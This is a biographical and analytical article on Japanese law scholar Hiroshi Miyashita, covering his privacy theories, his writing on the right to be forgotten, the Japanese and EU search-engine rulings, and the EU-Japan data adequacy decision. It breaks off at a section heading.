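# Hiroshi Miyashita: career and work on privacy, data protection and AI

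## Legal training, government work and first university post (to 2012)

Hiroshi Miyashita (宮下紘) is a Japanese scholar of constitutional and information law and a professor in the Faculty of Policy Studies at Chuo University. He writes mostly about privacy, including what the right protects, whom it binds, and how Japanese law on personal information compares with American and European law. He was a doctoral student in 2005, when Japan's first personal information statute for private business took full effect. He then worked in the Cabinet Office unit responsible for personal information protection, and has since explained the Japanese system to foreign readers and other countries' systems to Japanese readers.

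### Privacy, data protection and the Japanese statute

The right to privacy is a person's legal claim to be free from intrusion and, on many accounts, to control information about themselves. Data protection means rules on how organisations collect, use, share and secure information about people, whether or not it is secret. For example, a shop that keeps a customer's home address on file has duties about how it uses that address, even if the customer's neighbours already know it.

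No Japanese statute spells out a right to privacy, as Sekiguchi (2024) notes in *日本の個人情報政策における「保護」と「活用」*, a doctoral thesis on the protection and use of personal information. Lawyers generally derive the right from Article 13 of the constitution, which protects the pursuit of happiness. The Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which the Diet passed in May 2003, governs data protection. Its stated purpose is to protect individuals' rights and interests while taking account of the usefulness of personal information. It covers information that can identify a living person, either alone or when easily matched with other information. In outline, a business must specify its purpose for using the information and keep to it, obtain the information by proper means, keep it secure, and usually get consent before passing it to a third party.

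The European Union has its own comprehensive data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which followed a 1995 directive and has applied since May 2018. It covers both public and private bodies and limits transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU unless, for instance, the European Commission has found that those countries protect it adequately.

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) supervises Japan's Act today, but the Act originally had no single regulator. In *Changing Privacy and Data Protection in Japan*, Miyashita (2009) described how each minister supervised the businesses in their own field and could collect reports, give advice, make recommendations and issue orders. He considered this effective because ministers knew their industries. He reported that unauthorised disclosures fell from 1,556 in fiscal 2005 to 848 in fiscal 2007,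 which supports his view. But he also reported that in fiscal 2007 ministers collected reports from businesses only 83 times and issued no recommendations or orders, so they may have persuaded businesses to comply or may simply have been lenient.

### Doctoral work on the reach of the constitution

Miyashita completed the doctoral course in law at Hitotsubashi University in March 2007 and holds an LL.D. from there, according to *MIYASHITA Hiroshi*, Chuo University's record of his degrees and publications. He spent part of that time in North Carolina as a research fellow of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science.

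His main subject was the state action doctrine, the American rule that constitutional rights bind the state but not private parties. Courts make exceptions, treating private conduct as the state's own when the state is heavily involved in it or when it has a public character or function, as Enoki explains in *ステイト・アクション法理にみる「国家」*. American courts widened these exceptions until the late 1960s, in cases about private racial discrimination, company towns and shopping centres, and have tended to narrow them since.

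Japanese lawyers call the problem the effect of rights between private persons. Large companies can threaten individuals much as a state can, and Inoue asks in *人権の私人間効力論における｢実体」問題の解決に向けて* whether constitutional rights apply between private parties and, if so, how and how far. *基本権の私人間効力・再論* (2005) records that the courts and most scholars settled on "indirect application". Under this approach, judges interpret contract and tort law in light of constitutional values, but one citizen cannot sue another directly under the constitution.

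Miyashita wrote about this problem repeatedly between 2004 and 2008. Chuo University lists two articles from 2004, one on the foundations of constitutional effect on private parties and one on the scope of constitutional law in "the age of privatization". It also lists a two-part reconsideration of the line between public and private (2006–2007) and a 69-page theoretical framework for the doctrine (2008). Privatisation makes the question pressing because it moves public work to private organisations. Metzger argues in *Privatization as Delegation* that once governments hand their programmes to contractors, a constitution that sharply separates public from private no longer matches the way government operates.

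Miyashita (2005) wrote in *プライヴァシーという憲法上の権利の論理* that the constitution in principle applies to public power, so one private party cannot violate another's constitutional right to privacy. Private parties can still commit a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim may sue. He criticized theorists for conflating the constitutional right to privacy with the right protected by tort law.

To show this, he sorted American theories of privacy by the kind of person each one imagines. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, the Boston lawyers whose 1890 article launched the right "to be let alone", started from an individual with an inviolate personality. Robert Post started from a member of a community and treated intrusion as a breach of its rules of civility. Nancy Rosenblum looked for a middle way, in which privacy lets people retreat from the calculating life of the market and express themselves. Miyashita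 found individuals and communities in all of these accounts but no state, so they could explain a claim against a newspaper or a neighbour but not, on their own, a claim against the government.

As a Supreme Court justice, Brandeis dissented in 1928 from a ruling that allowed government wiretapping, and recast the right to be let alone as a right against the government. The Court accepted a constitutional right to privacy in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), which concerned contraception and married couples. A well-known objection is that *Griswold* seems to revive *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of freedom of contract. Miyashita went back to the oral argument in *Griswold* to answer this objection. Thomas Emerson, who argued for the appellants, had expressly declined to rely on *Lochner* and pointed to two rulings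 from the 1920s, in which the Court struck down a ban on teaching German to young children and a law compelling children to attend public schools. Unlike *Lochner*, which protected commerce, these rulings protected family life and upbringing.

Miyashita turned to the philosopher Thomas Nagel for the theory behind these cases. Nagel argued that a line between public and private shields people from the gaze of others and keeps private matters from crowding out public business. His example was the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, which pushed aside questions that Congress should have been debating. Miyashita concluded that privacy serves self-government as well as personal fulfilment, and can therefore stand beside freedom of expression as a constitutional right.

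He admitted that a private sphere this wide might make the other constitutional freedoms redundant, and that communities do not fit easily between the individual and the state. He also left open how the theory would handle a person's claim to see, correct or delete a file, which is its most serious gap for data protection. A line between public and private explains why the police should stay out of a bedroom much better than it explains why a customer may inspect records that a company lawfully holds. If the constitution does not bind the company, the customer depends on whatever protection tort law and statutes such as the APPI provide. Miyashita returned to private power much later, in work on digital constitutionalism, the view that constitutional limits should also govern power exercised through digital technology.

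### The Cabinet Office

Miyashita worked in the Cabinet Office's Office of Personal Information Protection and attended meetings abroad as a Japanese delegate. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) profile *Hiroshi Miyashita* lists the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), the Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities and the privacy commissioners' conferences. Privacy Conference 2018's *Hiroshi Miyashita* confirms the government service. Neither profile gives his job title or the years he served, probably between the end of his doctoral course in 2007 and his first known university post in 2009.

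He began writing about policy at this time. In 2007 and 2008 he wrote a twelve-part series for *Toki no Horei*, a periodical on current legislation, about the present state and prospects of personal information protection. In September 2008 he wrote a survey of developments in other countries.

The international work of those years mostly aimed to make national systems cooperate. The OECD adopted a recommendation on cross-border enforcement of privacy laws in 2007, and Japan revised its Basic Policy in April 2008 to mention its support. In June 2007, APEC began a project to let personal information move between its economies while keeping someone accountable for it. Miyashita reported that Japan backed seven of the project's nine parts, but he did not describe any role of his own. Japan was in a weaker position at the commissioners' conferences, where its delegates represented a government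 with no recognised commissioner. As late as May 2011, it had no national data protection authority that met the conference's accreditation standards (The Korea Times, 2011).

### Surugadai University and the "new generation" of privacy

By 2009 Miyashita was a lecturer in the Faculty of Law at Surugadai University. The university's law journal published his work from February 2010 to February 2013, including yearly reviews of US Supreme Court decisions, but these dates do not establish when he started or left the post.

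In October 2010 he gave talks in Jerusalem at an OECD conference for the thirtieth anniversary of its privacy guidelines and at the international conference of privacy commissioners. He discussed his ideas there with Alan Westin, the American scholar who in 1967 had defined privacy as control over information. This led to his 2011 article *プライバシー・個人情報保護の新世代*, on the "new generation" of privacy and personal information protection.

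It starts from services that were then new. Google had launched Street View in Japan in August 2008. In March 2011 the Fukuoka District Court rejected a claim over a Street View image of what looked like laundry on a balcony, because passers-by could have seen it and the picture was not especially sharp. Behavioural advertising sorted people into groups by their browsing. Personalised medicine depended on databases of genetic information that only specialists could interpret. Miyashita thought that surveillance no longer needed a single Big Brother, because anyone could watch anyone, and that it was often directed at people's data rather than at the people themselves.

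He then examined the two established ideas of privacy in turn. The right to be let alone was meant to restrain the gossip press of 1890, and courts applied it by asking whether a story was newsworthy. They cannot do that for everyone who publishes online. Courts hearing tort claims also look for one wrongdoer and one injury. On this point Miyashita followed the American scholar Daniel Solove, who had tested the four privacy torts that William Prosser drew from about 300 cases in 1960. A credit card company may keep the card number completely secure and still build a profile of the customer from purchases. The harm builds up as many firms collect, link and trade data over time, even if none of them does anything a court would recognise as an intrusion.

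The right to control one's own information, which Koji Sato brought into Japanese constitutional theory in 1970, was meant to be an improvement. In 2003 the Supreme Court protected even students' names, addresses, telephone numbers and student numbers from disclosure without their consent. Miyashita cited criticisms of this right by Paul Schwartz, another American scholar. People do not know which companies hold their data or how they process it. They agree to privacy policies without really deciding to, and companies then use that agreement as their justification, so the language of choice works as a trap. People who refuse to hand over data look as if they have something to hide. DNA is the extreme case, since almost nobody can read their own sequence, let alone control it.

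In his 2005 doctoral work, Miyashita based constitutional privacy on the line between public and private, but in 2011 he wrote that this line had collapsed. He argued that information was no longer clearly one or the other, and that people needed some privacy in the street as well. He still agreed with Nagel that privacy supports democratic debate.

Miyashita surveyed possible next approaches to privacy and chose none. Solove proposed giving up the search for one definition and classifying sixteen kinds of problem, from surveillance to interference with decisions. Jonathan Zittrain and Lawrence Lessig looked to copyright and property, reasoning that an author and a data subject both lose control of something that is theirs. Miyashita saw the appeal, since property law might let people demand payment for the use of their data, but he doubted that ownership could cover every privacy problem.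 He also noted that copyright holders can usually point to a commercial loss, while privacy victims often cannot.

Miyashita's own contribution was a set of cautions. He argued that the meaning of privacy changes with context, so scholars should ask why it deserves protection before they ask what it is. He also argued that rules need to work across borders while taking account of Japanese culture, and that a basic right should not be left to the legislature alone. This is modest for an article announcing a new generation, and Miyashita himself called it little more than an introduction to the debate. His diagnosis has held up better than his remedies. Otonashi, in *プライバシー権の再構成*, found that control over one's information was still the prevailing Japanese theory, and proposed replacing it with a right to have one's information handled properly.

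Miyashita wrote his other article of September 2011, *The evolving concept of data privacy in Japanese law*, for foreign readers. In it he asked how Japan had overcome a culture of respecting the community at the cost of private interests, which he traced to *bushido*, the samurai code. Courts recognised a right to protect private life in the 1960s, and technology later led to the idea of control over personal information and to new legislation. He presented control as the latest stage of this history, whereas in the Japanese article he described it as already failing. The two articles are compatible if the English one is read as an account of how the law arose and the Japanese one as a doubt about whether it could last.

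The cultural argument is the weaker of the two. Miyashita had presented it at more length in 2009 as a personal view, based largely on the samurai ethic and a motto about sacrificing private interests to the public. He wrote that when a Japanese company leaked data, the harm lay less in lost control over the data than in the damage to the company's relationship with its customers. His best evidence was a recent case in which Mitsubishi UFJ Securities leaked information on about 50,000 customers in April 2009, apologised in five newspapers and offered each of those customers 10,000 yen. The response fits his account, though a company worried about lawsuits might have done the same.

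By May 2012 he was writing about the right to be forgotten, a claim to have personal information erased or removed from search results when keeping it available is no longer justified. He called it the future of the right to privacy in the title of his article that month. In September he published *The Right to Privacy of Louis D. Brandeis* (2012), a sixty-page work on what Brandeis wrote in the 1890 article, at 34, and in his dissent in the wiretapping case, at 71.

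## Chuo University, research abroad and a theory of privacy

According to a Chuo University interview page, Miyashita joined the Cabinet Office as an administrative official in 2007, became an associate professor at Surugadai in 2011, and moved to Chuo's Faculty of Policy Studies as an associate professor in April 2013. Japan's national database of research grants lists him as an associate professor at Chuo until fiscal 2020 and as a professor from fiscal 2021. The promotion probably took effect in April 2021, when the Japanese academic year began.

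At Chuo, he wrote thirty numbered "privacy news" columns on current disputes for *Toki no Horei* between August 2013 and January 2016, according to the university's publication list. Their subjects included American mass surveillance, a facial recognition camera at Osaka station and the privacy of Ebola patients.

### Research abroad

Miyashita was a visiting researcher at Harvard Law School in 2012. He studied data privacy there and sat in on constitutional law lectures, in which the teacher questioned students for ninety minutes without giving answers. He brought this method back to Japan. According to a later version of the Chuo interview, he also took his Chuo seminar to Boston and New York, where the students met Jonathan Zittrain, and in alternate years to Europe.

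His best-documented research stay abroad was at the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where he spent April and May 2016 (Brussels Privacy Hub, 2016). He wanted to learn why Europeans treat data protection as a fundamental right, to explain Japanese ideas of privacy to them, and to see how close the 2015 amendment had brought Japan's law to Europe's. He found more similarities than differences, but thought Japan still relied mostly on the "soft power" of social norms and should learn from the "hard power" of European regulators.

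The third post was at CRIDS, a centre for research on information, law and society at the University of Namur in Belgium. According to his IAPP profile, the purpose was data privacy research. The start date and length of the stay are not on record, but his biography for Privacy Conference 2018 already listed Namur, so he had been there by then. A grant record dated 1 April 2018 also lists joint research with the University of Göttingen in Germany, but does not show whether he stayed there.

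### Liberty, dignity and respect

In July 2015, Chuo University Press published Miyashita's 344-page book *Restoring the Right to Privacy: The Clash of Liberty and Dignity*, which won the Telecom Social Science Award. He had been comparing American and European approaches to privacy since at least March 2010, when he published the first part of an article on the conflict between them. According to his report on a Chuo research grant, the book's first chapter covers Brandeis and the second covers American theories of privacy as freedom from government.

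Miyashita argues that American law developed the right to privacy from individual liberty, European law from human dignity, and Japanese law from respect for the individual.

He traces the differences to history. Americans feared the state, and Brandeis turned that fear into a right in his dissent on wiretapping. Europeans remembered class societies in which an address revealed a person's rank. They also remembered the Nazis, who used punch cards recording names, addresses, languages and hair colour to find Jews in hiding. In *Between Human Beings and Data*, an essay for Chuo University, Miyashita (2018) connects this memory with the EU's decision to make data protection a fundamental right. In Japan, privacy grew out of etiquette against prying into other people's affairs. The courts then built a legal right on Article 13 of the constitution, under which all people "shall be respected as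 individuals". The plaintiff in the first Japanese privacy lawsuit was the man on whom Yukio Mishima had modelled a character in his novel *After the Banquet*.

The American legal scholar James Whitman had made the contrast between liberty and dignity well known in 2004, and other Japanese writers use it too. Kazuaki Sato draws it in much the same terms in *わすれられる権利の国際比較*, an international comparison of the right to be forgotten. The Japanese part is more Miyashita's own, but it is also the least settled. The essay's heading for Japan is "Respect?", with a question mark. Etiquette, a custom among neighbours, differs from constitutional respect for the individual, a legal principle that is itself hard to tell apart from European dignity.

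The contrast describes later American law better than its origins. In 1890, Warren and Brandeis wrote about newspapers and an "inviolate personality", which sounds more like dignity than like freedom from government.

### One old notice under three systems

Miyashita's main test case was the right to be forgotten. In March 2014 he published a 38-page article on the battle over the right. *「忘れられる権利」の位置付けに関する一考察* (Murata, 2016) cites it among the earlier Japanese studies of the subject.

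Two months later, on 13 May 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided the case of Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard. Google searches still led to a sixteen-year-old notice on a newspaper's website about the forced auction of his property. The court required Google to remove the link, as Narihara (2020) recounts in *検索エンジンをめぐる表現の自由と人格権*, a study of search engines, free expression and personality rights.

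If privacy rests on dignity, Costeja González does not need to show that the notice was false or unlawful. It is enough that the information has become irrelevant or excessive with the passage of time. The harder question is why Google should answer for it when the newspaper wrote it. Bookshops, after all, do not usually answer for what is in the books they sell. Miyashita (2016), in *The "Right to Be Forgotten" and Search Engine Liability*, a working paper for the Brussels Privacy Hub, divided the court's answer into three steps:

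- A search engine does something different from the original publisher. It collects, indexes, stores and displays data on its own account.
- This activity harms the person in addition to whatever harm the publisher has done.
- The search engine plays a decisive part in spreading the information, because it makes an obscure page easy to find.

Basing privacy on liberty leads to the opposite result, because a right against the government gives Costeja González no claim against Google, a private company. A court order requiring Google to delete a true report would itself be state interference with liberty. Miyashita supported this with *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a rape victim's claim against a newspaper that had printed her full name. In Europe, by contrast, Google removed a link to an article about a rape from the results for the victim's name. At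 least one American court has also treated search results as constitutionally protected opinions, and the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for what others write.

Respect for the individual leads to a less certain result, because it gives a Japanese judge a reason to help Costeja González but no rule for deciding when to do so. Etiquette might keep a neighbour from mentioning the auction, but it does not affect an automated index. Japanese courts can protect personality rights through tort law, and in 1994 the Supreme Court found for a person whose criminal record had appeared in a book twelve years after the verdict. The court asked whether the interest in keeping the past private outweighed the public interest. But that case concerned an author, and Miyashita thought the legal position of someone who only provides links was still unsettled. The APPI did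 not settle it either, because lawyers did not regard a search engine as a "personal information database" under the Act.

In his 2016 paper, Miyashita also wrote that the outcomes differ partly because each system has its own rules on when an online intermediary is liable. He thought the 2014 ruling seemed to contradict a 2010 case about Google's advertising service, in which the same European court had interpreted the EU's e-commerce rules as exempting a provider whose role was "merely technical, automatic and passive". He noted that the e-commerce rules predated the wide use of search engines, and that only data protection had the rank of a fundamental right. This corrects the book's thesis, because dignity alone cannot explain the result if two rulings from the same dignity-based system point in different directions.

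### The free-expression objection

Google objected to the 2014 ruling, arguing that the information was true, even if inconvenient, and that deleting it violated the public's right to know. Zittrain told Miyashita's students that the right to be forgotten could threaten free expression and have a chilling effect, and that people should remember what the internet had given them.

Miyashita replied that the right is powerful but not absolute. Article 17 of the GDPR provides for erasure but makes an exception for freedom of expression and information. The 2014 ruling also left the newspaper's notice online, and he liked to ask his students why the court had stopped there. He then turned one of Zittrain's own observations into an argument. If only passive intermediaries escape liability, a company can choose to be passive, and the less it does about removal requests, the safer it becomes.

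This is a better reply to the charge of censorship than to the worry about the right to know. Search engines add to the harm because people find things through them, but for the same reason, removing a link makes information harder for the public to find even when the page stays up. Narihara likewise points out that search engines support free expression and the right to know in practice, while also putting privacy and reputation at risk. Courts still have to weigh these interests, and Miyashita's paper gives them little guidance on how to do so.

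Under the GDPR, one ground for erasing data is that the person has withdrawn the consent on which its processing depended. Miyashita therefore thought the right to be forgotten could be traced to "informational self-determination", the German-inspired idea that people should decide what happens to information about them. In 2011 he had described control over one's own information as a failing second generation of privacy, because people consent without really choosing. The right to be forgotten partly repairs that failure by letting people change their minds later, but it does not help someone who never learns who holds the data.

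### The Japanese rulings

Japan's leading case began when police arrested a man in November 2011 on suspicion of paying for sex with a child. A court fined him. About three years later, Google searches still returned reports of the arrest, and he asked for their removal. In December 2015 the Saitama District Court ruled for him, holding that even a person with a criminal record has a "right to be forgotten" after a certain period, depending on the nature of the crime. The press reported it as the first Japanese ruling to recognise the right, according to *検索結果の削除と忘れられる権利* (2019), an article on the case in Tokai University's law journal.

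The Tokyo High Court reversed the decision in July 2016. It found no such right in Japanese law and reasoned that existing claims to privacy and reputation already covered everything in the idea. It treated search results as the search engine's own expression, so the company could be liable for them, but removing them would also restrict expression.

Other courts were just as divided. In two cases Miyashita listed, the Tokyo District Court left a five-year-old fraud charge in the search results on 28 October 2016, and the Yokohama District Court removed a five-year-old arrest three days later. In *日本における「忘れられる権利」に関する裁判例および議論の状況*, a survey of the case law, Sogabe (2016) found that some judges simply balanced the two interests while others required an obvious violation. He also found that few scholars wanted new legislation. Miyashita blamed the confusion on the APPI, which did not address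 search engines. He had already faced the problem at the Cabinet Office, where he found it hard to decide whether to support deletion when scholars recognised a right to it but the statute provided only for a "request".

The Supreme Court dismissed the man's appeal on 31 January 2017 (Kuroda, 2017, *The Supreme Court Disallowed the Deletion of Google's Search Results*). The court weighed his interest in keeping the arrest private against the reasons for showing the results, and it would order removal only where the private interest clearly prevailed. It ruled against him because child prostitution was still a matter of public concern. The court did not mention a right to be forgotten.

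Miyashita published an article on the right that March and another in June on the court's test and how the right might develop. In January 2018 he still listed deletion among the rights Japan needed to establish, so he evidently did not think the ruling had established it.

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in the next important ruling, on 24 June 2022, when it ordered Twitter to delete posts about a man's 2012 arrest for trespass. The posts had relied on news reports that the news sites had since taken down, and the man held no public position. This time the court required him to show only that his interest outweighed the reasons for keeping the posts up, not that it *clearly* outweighed them. Miyashita wrote a six-page commentary on the judgment for the law reports journal *Hanrei Jiho* in February 2023. Together the two rulings make the test depend partly on the kind of service,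 the issue Miyashita had pressed in 2016 when he asked what sort of actor a search engine is.

From 2020 to 2023 he also led a publicly funded project on "oblivion" and privacy. It covered European human rights cases on newspaper archives, the relation between Japan's amended APPI and private claims for erasure, and a 2019 ruling by the EU court that European law does not oblige Google to remove links worldwide. In 2016 Miyashita had warned against a "double standard" in which a link is removed in one region but still visible in another. The 2019 ruling largely allows that result, though requiring worldwide removal would let one region decide what the rest of the world can find.

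### Profiling and the 2018 essay

Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's traits or behaviour. Unlike a search engine, which finds old reports, it can produce information that nobody has ever published. Miyashita wrote about this danger for general readers in *ビッグデータの支配とプライバシー危機* (Control of Big Data and Privacy Crisis), a 256-page paperback that Shueisha published in March 2017. The book and *Restoring the Right to Privacy* came out of the same grant, which funded research that included the right to object to profiling.

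In his January 2018 essay, Miyashita developed the two ideas in the book's title, control by data and a crisis of privacy. He wrote that people create data all day, such as when they pass a ticket gate or look up a restaurant, and that companies and governments use it to predict what people will do next. For instance, an American supermarket could estimate from a woman's purchases of lotion, supplements and a few other goods that there was an 87% chance she was pregnant. In one case, coupons for baby clothes reached a schoolgirl's home before her father knew she was pregnant. Chicago police used data to predict who was most likely to kill or be killed, and warned people on that basis. Miyashita also feared that employers and insurers would use genetic information against people from birth.

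The supermarket case is his strongest example, because the store exposed a secret without leaking anything. His example from politics is weaker. He wrote that analysis of "likes" on social media had reportedly predicted Donald Trump's victory and the British vote to leave the EU, but the headline of the newspaper article he cited was only a question about whether such analysis had influenced the votes.

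Etiquette cannot restrain any of this, he argued, because artificial intelligence and robots will not observe it. He wanted Japan to adopt a set of legal rights, drawing on both European and American law:

- a right not to be judged by automatic processing alone
- limits on how long organisations may keep data
- a right to deletion
- remedies for discrimination and prejudice caused by data
- a right to take one's data from one company to another, as a check on monopolies

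The first of these may do less than he hoped. A police officer who reads a list and then decides whom to visit has not relied on automatic processing alone, and sending a coupon hardly amounts to judging the person who receives it. The remedies for discrimination would also not help the schoolgirl, who objects that the store worked out something true about her.

His underlying idea is broader than the list. He defined the core of privacy as preventing others from drawing a person's portrait from data without permission, so that people can construct their own selves. The image comes from Warren and Brandeis, who wanted protection from "pen portraiture", and he had updated it to "internet portraiture" in 2016. Privacy in this definition is still a form of control, but over the picture that emerges from the data rather than each item. This answers his 2011 objection that nobody can keep track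 of every item, although people would still have to know that a profile exists before they could contest it.

The essay also makes the contrast between America and Europe less sharp. Miyashita noted that Brandeis had attacked the "curse of bigness" in giant corporations, and he saw the same concern in the US Federal Trade Commission's actions against internet companies. On this reading, liberty can need protection from private power as well as from the state.

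He went further in a 2017–2019 research project subtitled "From Collision to Settlement". Its final report, *Theory and Policy of Information Privacy Right* (Miyashita, 2021), kept the contrast but found some agreement between the two sides on a "human-centric" ideal, in which people are the subject and data the object. He had used the same formula in 2018 to argue for reform in Japan, so his theory of why the three systems differ was also becoming an argument for what they could share.

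## Data transfers between the EU and Japan

The differences between European and Japanese law matter most to companies when they move data. For example, the GDPR restricts how a Japanese carmaker with a plant in France can send its French employees' payroll records to Tokyo. The EU and Japan spent almost three years negotiating an arrangement to make such transfers easier, and Miyashita wrote about both the negotiations and the result.

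### How an adequacy decision works

An adequacy decision is the European Commission's formal finding that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough to receive it from the EU without extra safeguards. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining data adequacy* that the country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to that of EU law. According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page, a transfer to that country then counts as a transfer within the EU.

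Without a decision, the carmaker has to arrange its own safeguards, such as standard contract clauses or binding rules for the whole corporate group. Even with a decision, the GDPR applies directly to a Japanese company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

The test comes from a 2015 case brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximillian Schrems, in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down an earlier arrangement for transfers to the United States. The test does not require identical laws. The Commission examines the country's data protection rules, its regulator, the remedies open to individuals and the government's access to data that companies hold, then issues a draft decision. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives an opinion, and the European Parliament may pass a resolution,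 but neither can veto the decision. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years.

### What Japan changed and what it kept

Miyashita described Japan's preparations in "The impact of the GDPR in Japan", his chapter in McCullagh, Tambou and Bourton's *National Adaptations of the GDPR* (2019). In May 2015 the Japanese government told the Diet that it had to settle five matters before seeking an adequacy decision. Japan had no independent regulator, no special category for sensitive data and no limits on sending data abroad. It also exempted small businesses, and people's right to make requests about their own data was unclear. The amendment passed that September dealt with all five, and the PPC took over from the ministers who had each supervised their own industry.

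Events in Japan also prompted the reform. In 2013 the public learned that a data analytics company could buy 43 million records, including travel card data, with names and some other details removed. Benesse, an education company, later leaked about 35 million items of customer data. The amendment therefore required businesses to keep records, in principle for three years, so that data could be traced. It also set rules for anonymised information so that companies could use large data sets with more confidence. Japan thus kept its older aim of balancing protection against the usefulness of data. It also kept separate laws for public bodies, which another ministry mostly supervised.

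Talks with the Commission began in April 2016, according to *Reflections on the GDPR Adequacy Assessment and Strategy of Japan*. Miyashita started his research stay in Brussels the same month. Some gaps remained after the amendment, and the PPC covered five of them with Supplementary Rules, which bind Japanese businesses only when they handle data received from the EU under the adequacy decision.

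| Subject | Ordinary Japanese rule in 2019 | Rule for data from the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Includes race, creed, social status and medical history | Also includes sex life, sexual orientation and trade union membership |
| Short-lived files | Exempt if the company will delete them within six months | Protected however long the company keeps them |
| Purpose | The recipient checks and records certain details of the transfer | The recipient also checks and records the purpose for which it received the data |
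| Sending data to a third country | Allowed on several grounds, including certification under APEC's privacy rules | Requires consent, equivalent protection in that country, or a contract or binding group rules |
| Anonymised data | The company must make the person unidentifiable and the data impossible to restore | Nobody at all may be able to reverse the process |

The Commission adopted its adequacy decision on 23 January 2019. According to *Cooperative Data Privacy*, it was the first since the GDPR took effect and the first mutual one. On the same day, Japan recognised the 31 countries of the European Economic Area. Under the PPC's rules, recognition depends on whether a country has equivalent laws and an independent regulator, and also on whether recognising it will help create new industries and a vigorous economy.

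### The gaps

Miyashita doubted whether Japanese courts would treat the Supplementary Rules as binding, because the PPC had made them without the Diet's involvement. The Commission maintained that the PPC could enforce them and that Europeans could rely on them in Japanese courts. Miyashita also questioned whether a company could lawfully protect two groups of people differently. Under the rules, a company must treat a record of a customer's sexual orientation as sensitive if the record was transferred from the EU, but not if the company collected it in Japan.

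He then listed what Japanese law still lacked compared with the GDPR:

- a definition of consent and a right to withdraw it
- a right to move one's data to another company
- rules on profiling
- a duty to report data breaches
- data protection officers
- heavy fines

The maximum penalty was a year in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen, about 4,000 euros. The GDPR allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

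European institutions raised many of the same points in December 2018. The EDPB welcomed how close the two systems had become, but worried about data being passed on from Japan to other countries, the vague notion of consent, and whether Europeans could get redress from Japanese authorities and courts. It wanted a review every two years. The Parliament added that the Japanese definition of personal data might not cover information that singles someone out without naming them. It also asked about mass surveillance and companies that voluntarily hand customer data to the authorities. Miyashita cited a newspaper report from January 2019 that prosecutors kept a list of about 290 companies that did so. The Commission adopted the decision anyway. Lynskey, who studied the EU's adequacy decisions, found that EU institutions disagree about how much protection EU law requires and that the Commission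 has become more prominent in these decisions since the GDPR.

Miyashita pointed out that Japan had already debated several of these concerns. A 2014 government policy outline had left profiling for later discussion. In March 2015 an official told the Diet that IP addresses and device identifiers were basically outside the definition of personal information. Miyashita therefore expected the next amendments to deal with most of the European criticisms and to incorporate the Supplementary Rules into the Act.

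He was partly right. A June 2020 amendment, in force since April 2022, removed the six-month exemption for everyone, so one of the special rules for European data became ordinary Japanese law. It also introduced a duty to report breaches, and the 2020 and 2021 amendments strengthened people's rights to see their data and object to its use, as the review text in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2023)275* (2023) records.

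### Status and trade agreements

The 2019 decision called for a first review within two years, but the Commission did not publish its report until 4 April 2023. The Commission found that the two systems had converged further (European Commission, 2023). The EDPB welcomed the review that July, according to Agence Europe's *EDPB welcomes mutual adequacy decision on transferring data from United States*.

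In September 2025 the two sides finished talks on extending the arrangement to universities and research. At the time it covered only the private sector, MLex reported in *Japan, EU data-protection chiefs agree to expand data-flow arrangement to academia* (2025). The two sides also agreed to intensify talks on the public sector and assess their progress by the end of that year, according to the European Commission's *Joint press statement* (2025). Future reviews will presumably cover Japan's July 2026 amendment, which eased limits on using personal data to develop AI, as Tuoi Tre News reported in *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

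Trade law may be a more serious threat to the arrangement than any single gap in the APPI. The EU-Japan trade agreement, which took effect in February 2019, lets each side set its own level of data protection. In his 2019 chapter, Miyashita warned that the agreement should not lower the level guaranteed by the adequacy decision. But he was broadly hopeful, arguing that adequacy did not require a "carbon copy" of European law and could help both sides recognise how far their ideas had converged. His chapter "EU-Japan mutual adequacy decision", published in December 2020 in a volume on EU-Japan relations, came out of a three-year research project on whether Japanese law gave equivalent protection and what Japan could learn from the EU's criticisms.

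In a later, harsher assessment, Miyashita found that Japan's standards for sending data abroad, and its enforcement of them, were weaker than the EU's and put individuals at risk, as Vink (2023) reports in *EU Data Adequacy and Digital Trade*. He did this work under a grant of 34,294 euros that the American consumer group Public Citizen and members of the Digital Trade Alliance received to find out whether they could challenge the adequacy decision in court. Japan has promised the EU that it will stop some transfers of European data to third countries, but it has also promised its trading partners that it will let data flow. Svetlana Iakovleva of the University of Amsterdam found that a country such as the United States could successfully sue Japan under trade law for restricting data flows.

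The groups that commissioned this work already thought the decision failed to protect Europeans, so it was research for one side of a possible lawsuit. Drechsler and Matsumi also see signs of a conflict between Japan's trade and adequacy commitments in *Caught in the middle* (2024), but they cite the same project, so their article is not fully independent confirmation.

### How European rules spread

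The GDPR affected Japan well before the decision. Miyashita wrote that "GDPR" had practically become a new Japanese word in 2018. The PPC translated the regulation, members of the Diet debated it, and lawyers in a newspaper survey ranked it the year's top overseas legal matter. Miyashita published a commentary, *EU General Data Protection Regulation*, in May 2018, the month the regulation began to apply.

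In *The Brussels Effect*, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gives a general explanation of how European rules can spread without a treaty. The EU has strict rules and a large, rich market that companies want access to. When running separate products or systems for different countries costs too much, companies follow the European rule everywhere. They may then ask their own governments to adopt it, so that domestic competitors face the same costs. According to Chuo University, Miyashita translated the chapter on the digital economy for the Japanese edition of May 2022. At the time, he was studying how the EU court's 2019 ruling on Google and the right to be forgotten affected other countries.

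Japan's experience only partly fits the theory. The government changed its law to gain a particular legal status, and the Supplementary Rules made it easier for companies to treat European data separately. The end of the six-month exemption fits better, because a rule written for Europeans later protected everyone in Japan.

### Hard power, soft power and the Rikunabi case

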